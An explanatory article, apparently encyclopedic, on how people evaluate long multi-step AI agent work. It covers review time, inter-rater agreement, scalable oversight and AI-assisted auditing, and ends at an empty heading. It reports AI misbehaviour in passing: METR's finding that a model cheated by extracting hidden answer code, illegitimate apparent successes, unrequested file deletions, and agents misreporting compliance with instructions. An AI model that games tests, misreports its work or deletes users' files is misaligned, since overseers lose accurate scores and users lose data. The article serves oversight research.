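# Human evaluation of long, multi-step work by AI agents

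## What is human evaluation of AI, and what changes with agents?

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces. They may say whether an answer is correct, which of two drafts is better, or whether a program does what its user wanted. Researchers call these evaluators by several names, including raters, annotators, labellers and graders. For years the output was usually a short text that an evaluator could read in a minute or so. An AI agent, however, works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a program that runs code, and it may leave the evaluator several long documents and a record of hundreds of actions to review.

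### What the judgements are for

Human judgements are used, first of all, to train models. A model can respond to the same request in many ways, and people's judgements determine which responses training makes more likely. If evaluators cannot tell good work from bad, their feedback is unreliable, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns that such feedback can reward behaviour that merely looks good.

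People also produce benchmark scores, which developers use to compare models on a fixed set of tasks. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, experts saw a work request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. A model's score is how often experts prefer its work to a human professional's. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

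People also audit runs, reading the record to learn what the score leaves out. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, point out in *Transect* (2026) that a final score does not show abandoned strategies, recoveries from error or attempts to game the test.

The newest use of human evaluation is to check AI judges, which are models that score other models' work in place of a person. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, so developers delegate it to cheaper but less accurate AI systems. To find out how much less accurate these systems are, researchers usually compare the AI judge's verdicts with gold labels, which are human judgements they treat as correct. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI judges on computer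 tasks, three annotators independently labelled each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action in it. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had data scientists read the AI judges' written criticisms and mark each as spot on, right about the place but poorly reasoned, or a false alarm.

Errors in any of these judgements affect both the agent's score and the training data. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes these effects for AI judges, and the same logic holds for people. An evaluator who rejects successful runs makes the agent look less capable than it is and discards good training examples. One who accepts failed runs inflates the score and adds bad examples to the training data.

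### The forms a judgement takes

The simplest form of human evaluation is a rating on a scale. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked investment bankers to rate how close an agent's work was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it stands). No AI output got a 5, though newer models have since overtaken those tested.

Evaluators can instead choose the better of two outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, so the better of two reports may still be useless.

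A pass-or-fail grade records only whether the work succeeded. A rubric gives more detail by having the evaluator check the work against a written list of criteria, which are often weighted. The banking rubrics of Lau and colleagues average 150 criteria per task, with weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The score is the weight of the criteria met, as a percentage of the total weight. If the total weight is 500 and the work fails only one critical criterion, with a weight of 10, it scores 98. Yet the bankers had reviewed every critical criterion to make sure that failing it would make the work unfit for a client.

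The same agents can compare quite differently on rubric scores and pass rates. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, agents' rubric scores are much closer together than their pass rates, because many criteria concern structure or format, which even failed attempts get right. In *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) use short rubrics of about four essential criteria per task, and pass an output only if it meets all of them. They add that the percentage of criteria met can still be more informative for training, since it rewards partial progress.

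Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues scaled up to modern neural networks, traditionally learns from comparisons. People cannot watch everything a model does during training, so the method trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would prefer. An evaluator sees two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, and picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and the sums over the two stretches, R(A) and R(B), give a predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A: exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). Equal sums give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people made, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as it can. People keep making new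 comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. When the researchers stopped collecting them early, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

### Agents, trajectories and deliverables

Pilditch and colleagues distinguish an AI model, which is a fixed set of network weights, from an AI agent, which is a model with tools in an environment where it can act. A customer-service agent, for example, can look up an order and issue a refund.

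A trajectory, which papers also call a transcript or a trace, is the full ordered record of one run: the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes the trajectory of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent observes a page, reasons and acts; the action produces a new page, and the cycle repeats until the final page. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake can carry forward into later steps. If the agent misreads a figure at step 30, everything it later calculates from that figure is wrong too.

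The deliverable is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a report, a spreadsheet, working code or a changed database, as distinct from the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evaluators can judge the deliverable or final state (outcome evaluation) or the steps in the trajectory (process evaluation), and each approach has drawbacks.

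### An invented example: the factory task

In an invented example, a finance director gives an agent a folder of company files, including annual accounts, loan contracts, budgets and old board papers, and asks whether the company can afford a second factory. After 180 tool calls, the agent returns a spreadsheet model of the company's cash over five years, a set of slides for the board and a short memo with a recommendation.

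Real benchmarks contain work much like this. The tasks of Lau and colleagues start with a request and a data room and end in Excel models, slide decks and memos. A run of 180 tool calls is much longer than the benchmark trajectories in *AgentPProf* (2026), which average between 8 and 52 operations, but much shorter than a research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed. In that run, the agent made 554 tool calls itself and launched 79 sub-agents, and the whole run generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

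Suppose the director had only asked for a paragraph explaining what working capital is. An evaluator with some finance training could judge the answer after reading it and perhaps looking something up. For the factory task, the same evaluator must first learn the context by reading enough of the folder to know what a good answer would contain. That can be a lot of reading. The simulated workplaces of Vidgen and colleagues hold 166 files on average, though not every task needs all of them. Some of the context, such as the conventions of the trade or the company's house style, is not in any file.

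The evaluator then opens each deliverable in its own program. In a spreadsheet, the evaluator checks the formulas as well as the visible numbers. Lau and colleagues found that one model's spreadsheets looked promising, but close inspection showed that it had typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them with formulas. If the director in the factory task changed the interest rate in such a spreadsheet, the cash forecast would not change.

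The evaluator also has to trace figures to their sources and from one file to another. In one slide deck from the banking study, a company's revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. That mismatch was easier to notice because the two numbers were close together. If the factory memo quotes a building cost that matches the slides and the spreadsheet, all three may still be wrong, and the evaluator can find the error only by checking the original quotation in the folder.

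Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. The GDPval experts often complained that some models ignored the reference data. Suppose the loan contracts in the factory folder forbid new borrowing above a certain limit, and the memo never mentions the limit. An evaluator who has not read the contracts will find the memo clear and persuasive.

An agent may also do something along the way that appears in none of its deliverables. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs (about one in 850), although no prompt had requested a deletion. Such deletions are rare, but an agent can produce an excellent spreadsheet and still have deleted last year's budget. Lù and colleagues asked their experts about side effects separately from success, and also whether the agent had repeated itself without making progress. The annotators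 for *CUARewardBench* (2025), another test of AI judges, also checked for unintended changes to the computer's final state.

### From two-second clips to whole books

Human feedback began with material that was easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues showed evaluators one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds to answer the average query. With 900 such comparisons, in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. Longer or less obvious material already seemed harder to judge. Except for the very shortest clips, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. In Q\*bert, the agent failed to beat the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are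 confusing to watch.

Four years later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) set out to train a model to summarise entire novels. Judging such a summary properly requires knowing the book, and their evaluators needed over 12 hours on average to read one. The team split each book into passages and had the model summarise each passage. The model then summarised batches of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book. At every level, evaluators compared summaries only with the text they summarised, which was either a passage of the book or a batch of lower-level summaries. This let them give feedback quickly without having read the book.

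It worked, up to a point. On a scale of 1 to 7, over 5% of the best model's book summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they remained well below human-written ones. Many read like lists of events. Splitting the book caused some of the faults. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The lowest-level summaries can also leave out a detail that becomes important 200 pages later, or a resentment that builds through many small remarks, and an evaluator higher up can't tell that it is missing. The loan limit in the factory folder could be lost the same way. Wu and colleagues also noticed that evaluators agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

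To find out how good the book summaries were, the team still had to assign two people to read each of 40 books in full.

### Why scalable oversight became a research aim

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this worry before either experiment, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, training would reward the robot according to how happy its user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot is trained on a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on that check by hiding the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight and suggested combining a small number of careful evaluations with many quick ones. For the factory task, the quick check might be whether the slides look professional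 and the totals add up.

Since then, the term "scalable oversight" has covered two rather different difficulties. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources, which suggests that the difficulty is a lack of time. But the same paper argues that on hard examples people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) emphasizes this second difficulty, defining scalable oversight as evaluation that stays effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. Jain and colleagues explain that some Google DeepMind researchers now prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can suggest merely covering more outputs.

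The distinction affects how researchers can test a proposed method. If the obstacle is time, they can have people spend that time once and compare the results, as Wu and colleagues did with 40 books. But *Foundational Challenges* notes that when people cannot judge the work well at all, it is hard to verify whether the method succeeded, because the human judgements that would normally be the check are themselves in doubt.

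## How much human time does evaluation take?

A shortage of time is easier to measure than a shortage of ability, because researchers only have to record how long evaluators took. The table below compares evaluation times from four studies, three of them described earlier. The fourth, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, had three experts compare pairs of evaluation kits. AI coding assistants wrote the kits, each of which contained a plan for testing an agent, such as a hotel-search assistant, and the code to run the tests.

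| What one evaluator judged | Average time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| One AI-written sentence (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 minutes (25.2 ratings an hour) | Researching the sentence online and labelling it |
| One agent run (Pisupati and colleagues) | 20 minutes for customer service, 30 for data-science code | Ruling on the steps that an AI judge had flagged |
| Two evaluation kits (Zhou and colleagues) | 68 minutes | Learning how the agent works, reading both kits and picking a winner on five criteria |
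| Two or more professional deliverables (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Over an hour | Reading the request and its files and ranking the deliverables |

The times range widely, but the evaluators, material and question also differ from row to row. The times therefore can't be used to work out how fast checking time grows as the work gets longer.

The times for agent runs are also shorter than a full check would take. Pisupati and colleagues gave annotators only runs in which an AI judge had flagged at least one step, and nobody had to search the other steps for errors the judge had missed. For a more complete check, they cite about two hours per run on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software problems.

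In their instructions, Zhou and colleagues allowed experts 15 to 20 minutes to study the agent and 20 to 30 minutes to evaluate each kit. About a quarter of the allotted time was therefore for background study, before the expert read any kits. The agents were fairly small, averaging 957 lines of code.

### From one judgement to a whole evaluation

The human time an evaluation needs is a product of three numbers:

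total hours = runs × evaluators per run × hours per run

If people judge something other than agent runs, the first number is how many items they judge. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, three experts judged each of 40 pairs, at 68 minutes per expert per pair. That comes to 136 hours, plus two hours of training for each expert.

The first two numbers can make a study large even when each judgement is short. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected three people's answers to each of 3,957 questions under each of three conditions, one without AI help and two with it, for a total of 35,613 judgements. These would take about 1,400 hours at the fact-checkers' pace, and almost 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

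Researchers use several evaluators per item because one person's answer is often wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, single ratings were correct 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. The team recruited people for 800 hours of rating to cover 1,918 sentences, or about 25 minutes per sentence, though it later discarded some ratings. Zhou and colleagues' experts, who preferred the researchers' own system in 79.5% of comparisons, agreed much more closely. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.923, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they still disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 pairs.

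Evaluating a run takes longer when the evaluator has more file types to open, more background to learn and more claims to trace, as in the factory task. The GDPval tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues' experts graded have only about two reference files and one or two deliverables on average, but a comparison still took over an hour. If the factory memo and slides contain 50 factual claims, and each takes as long to check as a sentence did in Jain and colleagues' study, checking the claims alone would take two hours.

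### A worked example: APEX-Agents

The number of runs grows quickly because the same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the agent is.

In APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues began with 33 simulated projects. For each project, professionals took roles such as partner or analyst and spent five to ten days producing the emails, spreadsheets and slides of a real assignment. They then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to do with those files, split evenly across investment banking, consulting and law. Eight agents attempted every task eight times, producing 30,720 trajectories.

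GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, and 11.0% on all eight. The last two figures can't be measured with a single attempt. A company needs the 40.0% figure to know what the agent can do at its best, and the 11.0% figure if it plans to leave the agent unsupervised.

At 20 minutes per trajectory, the lower of Pisupati and colleagues' two times, reading all 30,720 trajectories once would take 10,240 hours. That is about five years of work for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Having three evaluators read each trajectory would take about 15 person-years.

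Doing the tasks by hand would be much quicker than checking all the attempts. The experts estimated an average of 1.82 hours per task, so one person could complete the whole benchmark in about 870 hours. If checking an attempt takes 20 minutes, that is less than a fifth of the time needed to do the task, but each task has 64 attempts to check.

Vidgen and colleagues had an AI judge grade the final outputs, without seeing the trajectories, against about four criteria per task, which produced roughly 125,000 grades. To measure the judge's accuracy, experts also graded outputs, not trajectories, for 60 of the tasks, giving 747 grades. Human graders who looked only at outputs could have spent less than 20 minutes per run, since 422 of the 480 tasks require just a message, sometimes a single number. But if each grade took a minute, 125,000 grades would still take one person about a year of full-time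 work.

### How long agents' tasks have become

The best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR publishes it on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it evaluates new models.

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as its human time. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't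 necessarily work for two hours.

GPT-5, which METR added to the page in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026. In METR's fit to the models released since 2023, the horizon doubles about every 129 days.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. The rest are estimates, which can be quite inaccurate. Vidgen and colleagues' experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours for a sample of 96 tasks, but other experts who did the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that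 one correction to its statistical model might lower the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating runs count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they are left out. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

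METR's tasks need human review even though they have clear success criteria that a program can check. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, then several reviewers examine them and decide the scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, including fixing broken infrastructure. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

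### Does checking take longer as the work does?

If agents' tasks keep doubling in length, the time needed to check them may double too. Each available figure compares checking time with working time for only one kind of work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded an average of 109 minutes when an expert graded a task for the first time, against an estimated 404 minutes to do the task, so checking took about 27% as long as the work. For SWE-bench, Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours to annotate a run on a task that an experienced engineer could finish in about one hour. Much of the difference is probably because the GDPval experts only had to rank finished deliverables, whereas annotating a run means going through its steps.

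Neither ratio shows how evaluation time changes as tasks get longer. To measure that, researchers would have to time the same evaluators on short and long tasks of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues came close when they found that the time taken to judge video clips grew roughly in line with clip length, but the clips lasted only seconds.

If the 27% held for longer work, a 12-hour task would take a little over three hours to check. An evaluator with a 40-hour week could check 12 such tasks, compared with 22 tasks of GDPval's average length.

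Checking time may grow more slowly than that when long work has a short test. For example, running a program's tests takes no more of a person's time if the program took a month to write. But checking time may also grow faster, because the parts of a large piece of work have to agree with one another. Three deliverables make three pairs to compare, while ten make 45. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field, since some work, such as a board memo, can't be checked with a test suite.

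Review also limits how much time an agent can save its user. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times faster than an expert could. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the 109 minutes of review, and assumed that the expert would redo the task whenever the model's version was not better than the expert's, which was 61% of the time. The average task would then take about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working without the model, a speed-up of 1.12 times. Experts would have to redo less of a better model's work, but even if they never had to redo anything, 109 minutes of review would keep the speed-up below four times.

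### What one company did when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose output grew faster than its capacity to check it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

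The company reached the target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues estimate that AI's effect was somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company coped mainly by giving each change less human attention. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

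Multiplying those shares by the growth in volume suggests that the company ended up with about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The rest of the extra code was approved without comment or went through with no human review. Changes that got comments also took longer to merge. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026.

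The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Much of the earlier reviewing may have caught little that mattered, or these measures may miss the damage. He and colleagues point out that the measures leave out undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for its safer changes. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out a slower one. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools, so other companies may see different results.

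Reviewers elsewhere are also writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests with no traceable AI use, but their comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half on both human-written and AI-written changes.

An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people time, either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that adopted its Copilot reviewer. Their maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, handled about 10% more pull requests, and 14% more comments on each, than maintainers of projects without such a tool. Bots also submitted more and larger changes.

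## How reliable are human judgements of long agent work?

An evaluator can spend an hour on a run and still misjudge it. Researchers measure how reliable evaluators are in two ways. Accuracy is how often their judgements match an answer known to be correct. Inter-rater agreement is how often evaluators working independently reach the same judgement. Agreement is easier to measure because it doesn't require a known correct answer, and researchers often treat it as a stand-in for accuracy.

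### Agreement and accuracy

Evaluators can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose two evaluators check the factory memo without reading the loan contracts, and both wrongly pass it. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives a similar example: evaluators who always prefer longer answers will agree with one another even when length has nothing to do with correctness.

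Low agreement proves that some judgements are wrong, because when two evaluators disagree about whether a run passed, one of them must be mistaken. If they agree on 80% of runs, one of them is wrong about each of the other 20%, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 90%. It may be far lower, since they can both be wrong about runs on which they agree.

Adding a second evaluator doesn't always make judgements more reliable. In a pilot study for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), people checked AI-written research reports. The second evaluator often deferred to the first when the report's topic was slightly outside their speciality, which raised agreement without making the answers any more correct.

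### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can also flatter evaluators, because two people who pass most runs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators agree on 80% of runs, and each passes 70%. If they decided independently at random, they would both pass a run 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The evaluators achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more evaluators.

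Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high. If each evaluator passes 95% of runs and they agree on 90%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. In this case the two evaluators never fail the same run, so their agreement doesn't help identify the bad runs.

### Did the run fail, and where?

People agree quite well on whether a run succeeded. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that work across several computer applications, graduate students in AI read each run's full action history and screenshots and marked every item of a rubric. A second student independently labelled 30% of the runs of three agents. The two students agreed on overall success in 89.2%, 97.7% and 98.6% of cases, with kappas of 0.77, 0.88 and 0.86. The third agent has the highest agreement but not the highest kappa, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.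 The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 90% for the third agent and 81% for the second, presumably because the third agent's runs nearly all ended the same way.

Identifying where a failed run went wrong is harder. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to find the critical error in each of 486 failed runs, meaning the earliest step that would have turned failure into success if the agent had got it right and the rest had gone well. On 400 runs in which agents used tools and dealt with users, averaging 29 steps, agreement between annotators was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa). On 86 coding runs, averaging 120 steps, it was 0.67. The coding runs differ in subject as well as length, so either could explain the lower agreement.

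Long runs are hard to judge partly because they contain many mistakes. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 381 local errors, or 7.6 per run. Only one error per run was critical, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A few were harmless, such as miscounting four search results as two when no later decision used the count. An annotator therefore has to find the errors and then follow each one forward to see whether it mattered.

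### LongRCA Bench

Agreement was much lower in a larger study of long runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*. The runs averaged 156 recorded steps, and the tasks included coding, travel planning and using websites. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the root cause, defined as the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end. They also named the responsible role, such as the planner or the agent in charge of accommodation. Each annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

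One travel-planning run shows why the annotators' task was hard. The user wanted a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 73 of 223, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as if they covered two nights. The system later chose a room at $317. A verifier approved the budget, and the manager then corrected a different sum but not the room price. With flights at $596 and two nights at $634, the trip cost $1,230 before food. The search results didn't show whether prices were per night, so an annotator needed to know the benchmark's pricing rule to see the mistake.

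For 294 of the runs, more than one student submitted a full annotation, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Few of the disagreements were near misses, as the table shows.

| Pairs of annotators | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
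| 205 pairs who blamed the same role | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| 105 pairs who blamed different roles | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |

Much of the disagreement was thus about which agent was to blame. If a planner gives a poor instruction and another agent carries it out badly, two careful people can blame different agents for the failure. The study had rules for such cases, but the students still had to decide whether the instruction already contained the decisive error.

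If each run has one correct root cause, at most one of two differing answers can be right, so these figures limit the students' average accuracy on these pairs to at most about 70%. They don't set a minimum, and Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement does not show how accurate their final labels are. To produce those labels, two experts settled the disagreements and the team reviewed every run again, dropping 60 of 1,200. The published labels should be better than a single student's answer, though nobody has measured by how much.

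Practice may improve agreement. On 100 earlier runs used for calibration, the students chose the same step in only 24.7% of pairs. They then changed how they navigated the records and wrote down evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause, and their agreement rose on later runs. Those runs were different, so some of the improvement may have come from easier material.

Agreement was higher in *Failure as a Process* (2026), where two annotators reviewed each failed coding run and reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels. Both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They checked its evidence and finalised every label themselves, but a shared draft makes agreement easier and can lead both annotators to the same mistake. *SearchAuditor* (2026) had only one annotator for each failed search run, so agreement can't be calculated. An AI model had again first proposed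 where the errors might be. The runs averaged 73 messages, and the researchers considered it too slow to read them from end to end without guidance.

### DeepFact: how often experts are right

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using deep research reports, which AI agents write after searching for and reading many sources. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

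The evaluators were PhD students who had published in the field they were judging, such as public health or control theory. Each wrote six research questions, and AI systems produced reports in response. The student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers chose 40 claims from each report, based on the claims' importance and an automatic checker's estimate of how likely they were to be wrong. For each claim, the student decided whether the scientific literature supported it, contradicted it or left the matter open.

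The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of these claims. They had made 120 by altering sentences from real reports, for example by attaching the wrong citation, reversing cause and effect or overstating a finding. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The students knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which ones.

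Working without AI help, the human judges reported high confidence but judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143). They missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, since at most 23 of their 56 wrong judgements could have been rejections of true claims.

#### The audit-then-score procedure

The researchers then tried a different arrangement, in which experts settle disputes and the benchmark's labels can change. They call it audit-then-score. It starts from the experts' own labels and works as follows:

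1. An AI agent, the challenger, checks every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it proposes a new label and gives its evidence.
3. An expert, now acting as auditor, compares the proposal with the existing label and its justification, and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes become part of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

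The team ran this three times after the unaided round, each time with a more capable challenger. The first was a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, the second was the team's own fact-checking agent on the same model, and the third was that fact-checking agent on GPT-5. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the team warned them that both the agent's answers and their own could be wrong. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% in the unaided round to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

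The later rounds also took less expert time. The unaided round took 65.5% of the total, and the three audits together took the rest. The number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182.

#### What the planted errors mean for the result

Planted errors let researchers measure accuracy, because they know what they changed. When the researchers later showed the experts how they had made the hidden claims, the experts accepted 99.3% of the answers. But the team could plant only errors it knew how to make. It based them on mistakes it had seen real systems make in a pilot, which helps, but subtle errors that nobody spotted in the pilot could not serve as models.

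The experts' 60.8% accuracy on the hidden claims also depends on the mix of true and false claims. About 84% of the hidden claims were false, compared with 27% of the rest. A hypothetical expert who accepts 90% of true claims and catches 55% of false ones would score about 61% on the hidden claims but about 81% on the others. If the actual experts also tended to give claims the benefit of the doubt, their accuracy across everything they read was higher than 60.8%, but they still missed many of the errors that the check was meant to find.

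#### What the stronger challengers mean

Several things changed between rounds. The experts saw the same claims again, they had the agent's evidence, and the agent had improved. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from checking the claims again.

The first audit's results show that the experts did more than copy the agent. Of the 143 claims, the agent was right about 104, while the experts were right about 87 before the audit and 115 after it. They adopted the agent's correct answer on 32 claims that they had got wrong. On 23 claims where they had been right and the agent wrong, they kept their answer 19 times and changed it 4 times.

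There were also 16 claims that both had got wrong, and the experts corrected none of them, because the procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor. A mistake that the expert and the challenger share can remain until a better challenger disputes it. The 90.9% is therefore the accuracy of experts working with a series of agents, the last of them quite strong. It doesn't show that experts could catch an agent's errors when no other agent is good enough to point them out.

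The same team found evidence of errors in ExpertQA, an older dataset in which experts marked each sentence of chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. The team's agent disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. In 14 of those cases, the sentence made no checkable claim. The team gave 30 of the remaining 76 to experts who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict, and these experts agreed with the agent on 28. They could use search engines and AI tools, which may have led them towards the agent's answer. Still, a researcher who treated the original labels as correct would have counted most of those 28 as the agent's errors.

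### Judging the process from text alone

Evaluators may also have to judge whether an agent followed instructions about how to work. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied requests such as opening fifty files one at a time. Agents often promised to do this, then processed all the files in a single call. Evaluators can see the difference immediately in the tool log, but they may not see it in the agent's written reply.

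Ten volunteers without special expertise read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions, without the tool logs, and judged whether the agent had really complied, partly complied or only claimed to. Shin excluded one volunteer from the main result because that person had information about the tool calls. Among the other nine, Fleiss' kappa was 0.130, which is barely better than chance. With all ten it was 0.074. The agent had followed the instruction in 15 cases, but the majority of the nine recognised none of them.

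That last result is worse than guessing, since someone choosing at random among three answers would have got about five of the 15 right. The volunteers may have become suspicious of every promise, or they may have understood the categories differently from Shin.

Shin argues that no reader, human or AI, could reliably do better from the text, because analysing a text cannot add information to it. But the proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the agent's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, and the conclusion follows almost automatically from that assumption. Real replies may contain clues about the agent's behaviour, such as a detail that appears in only one of the fifty files.

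The study is also small, with a single author and no expert evaluators. It is reasonable evidence that an agent's own account is a poor basis for judging its process, but we can learn little from it about how well people would judge that process with the full record.

### Why evaluators make mistakes

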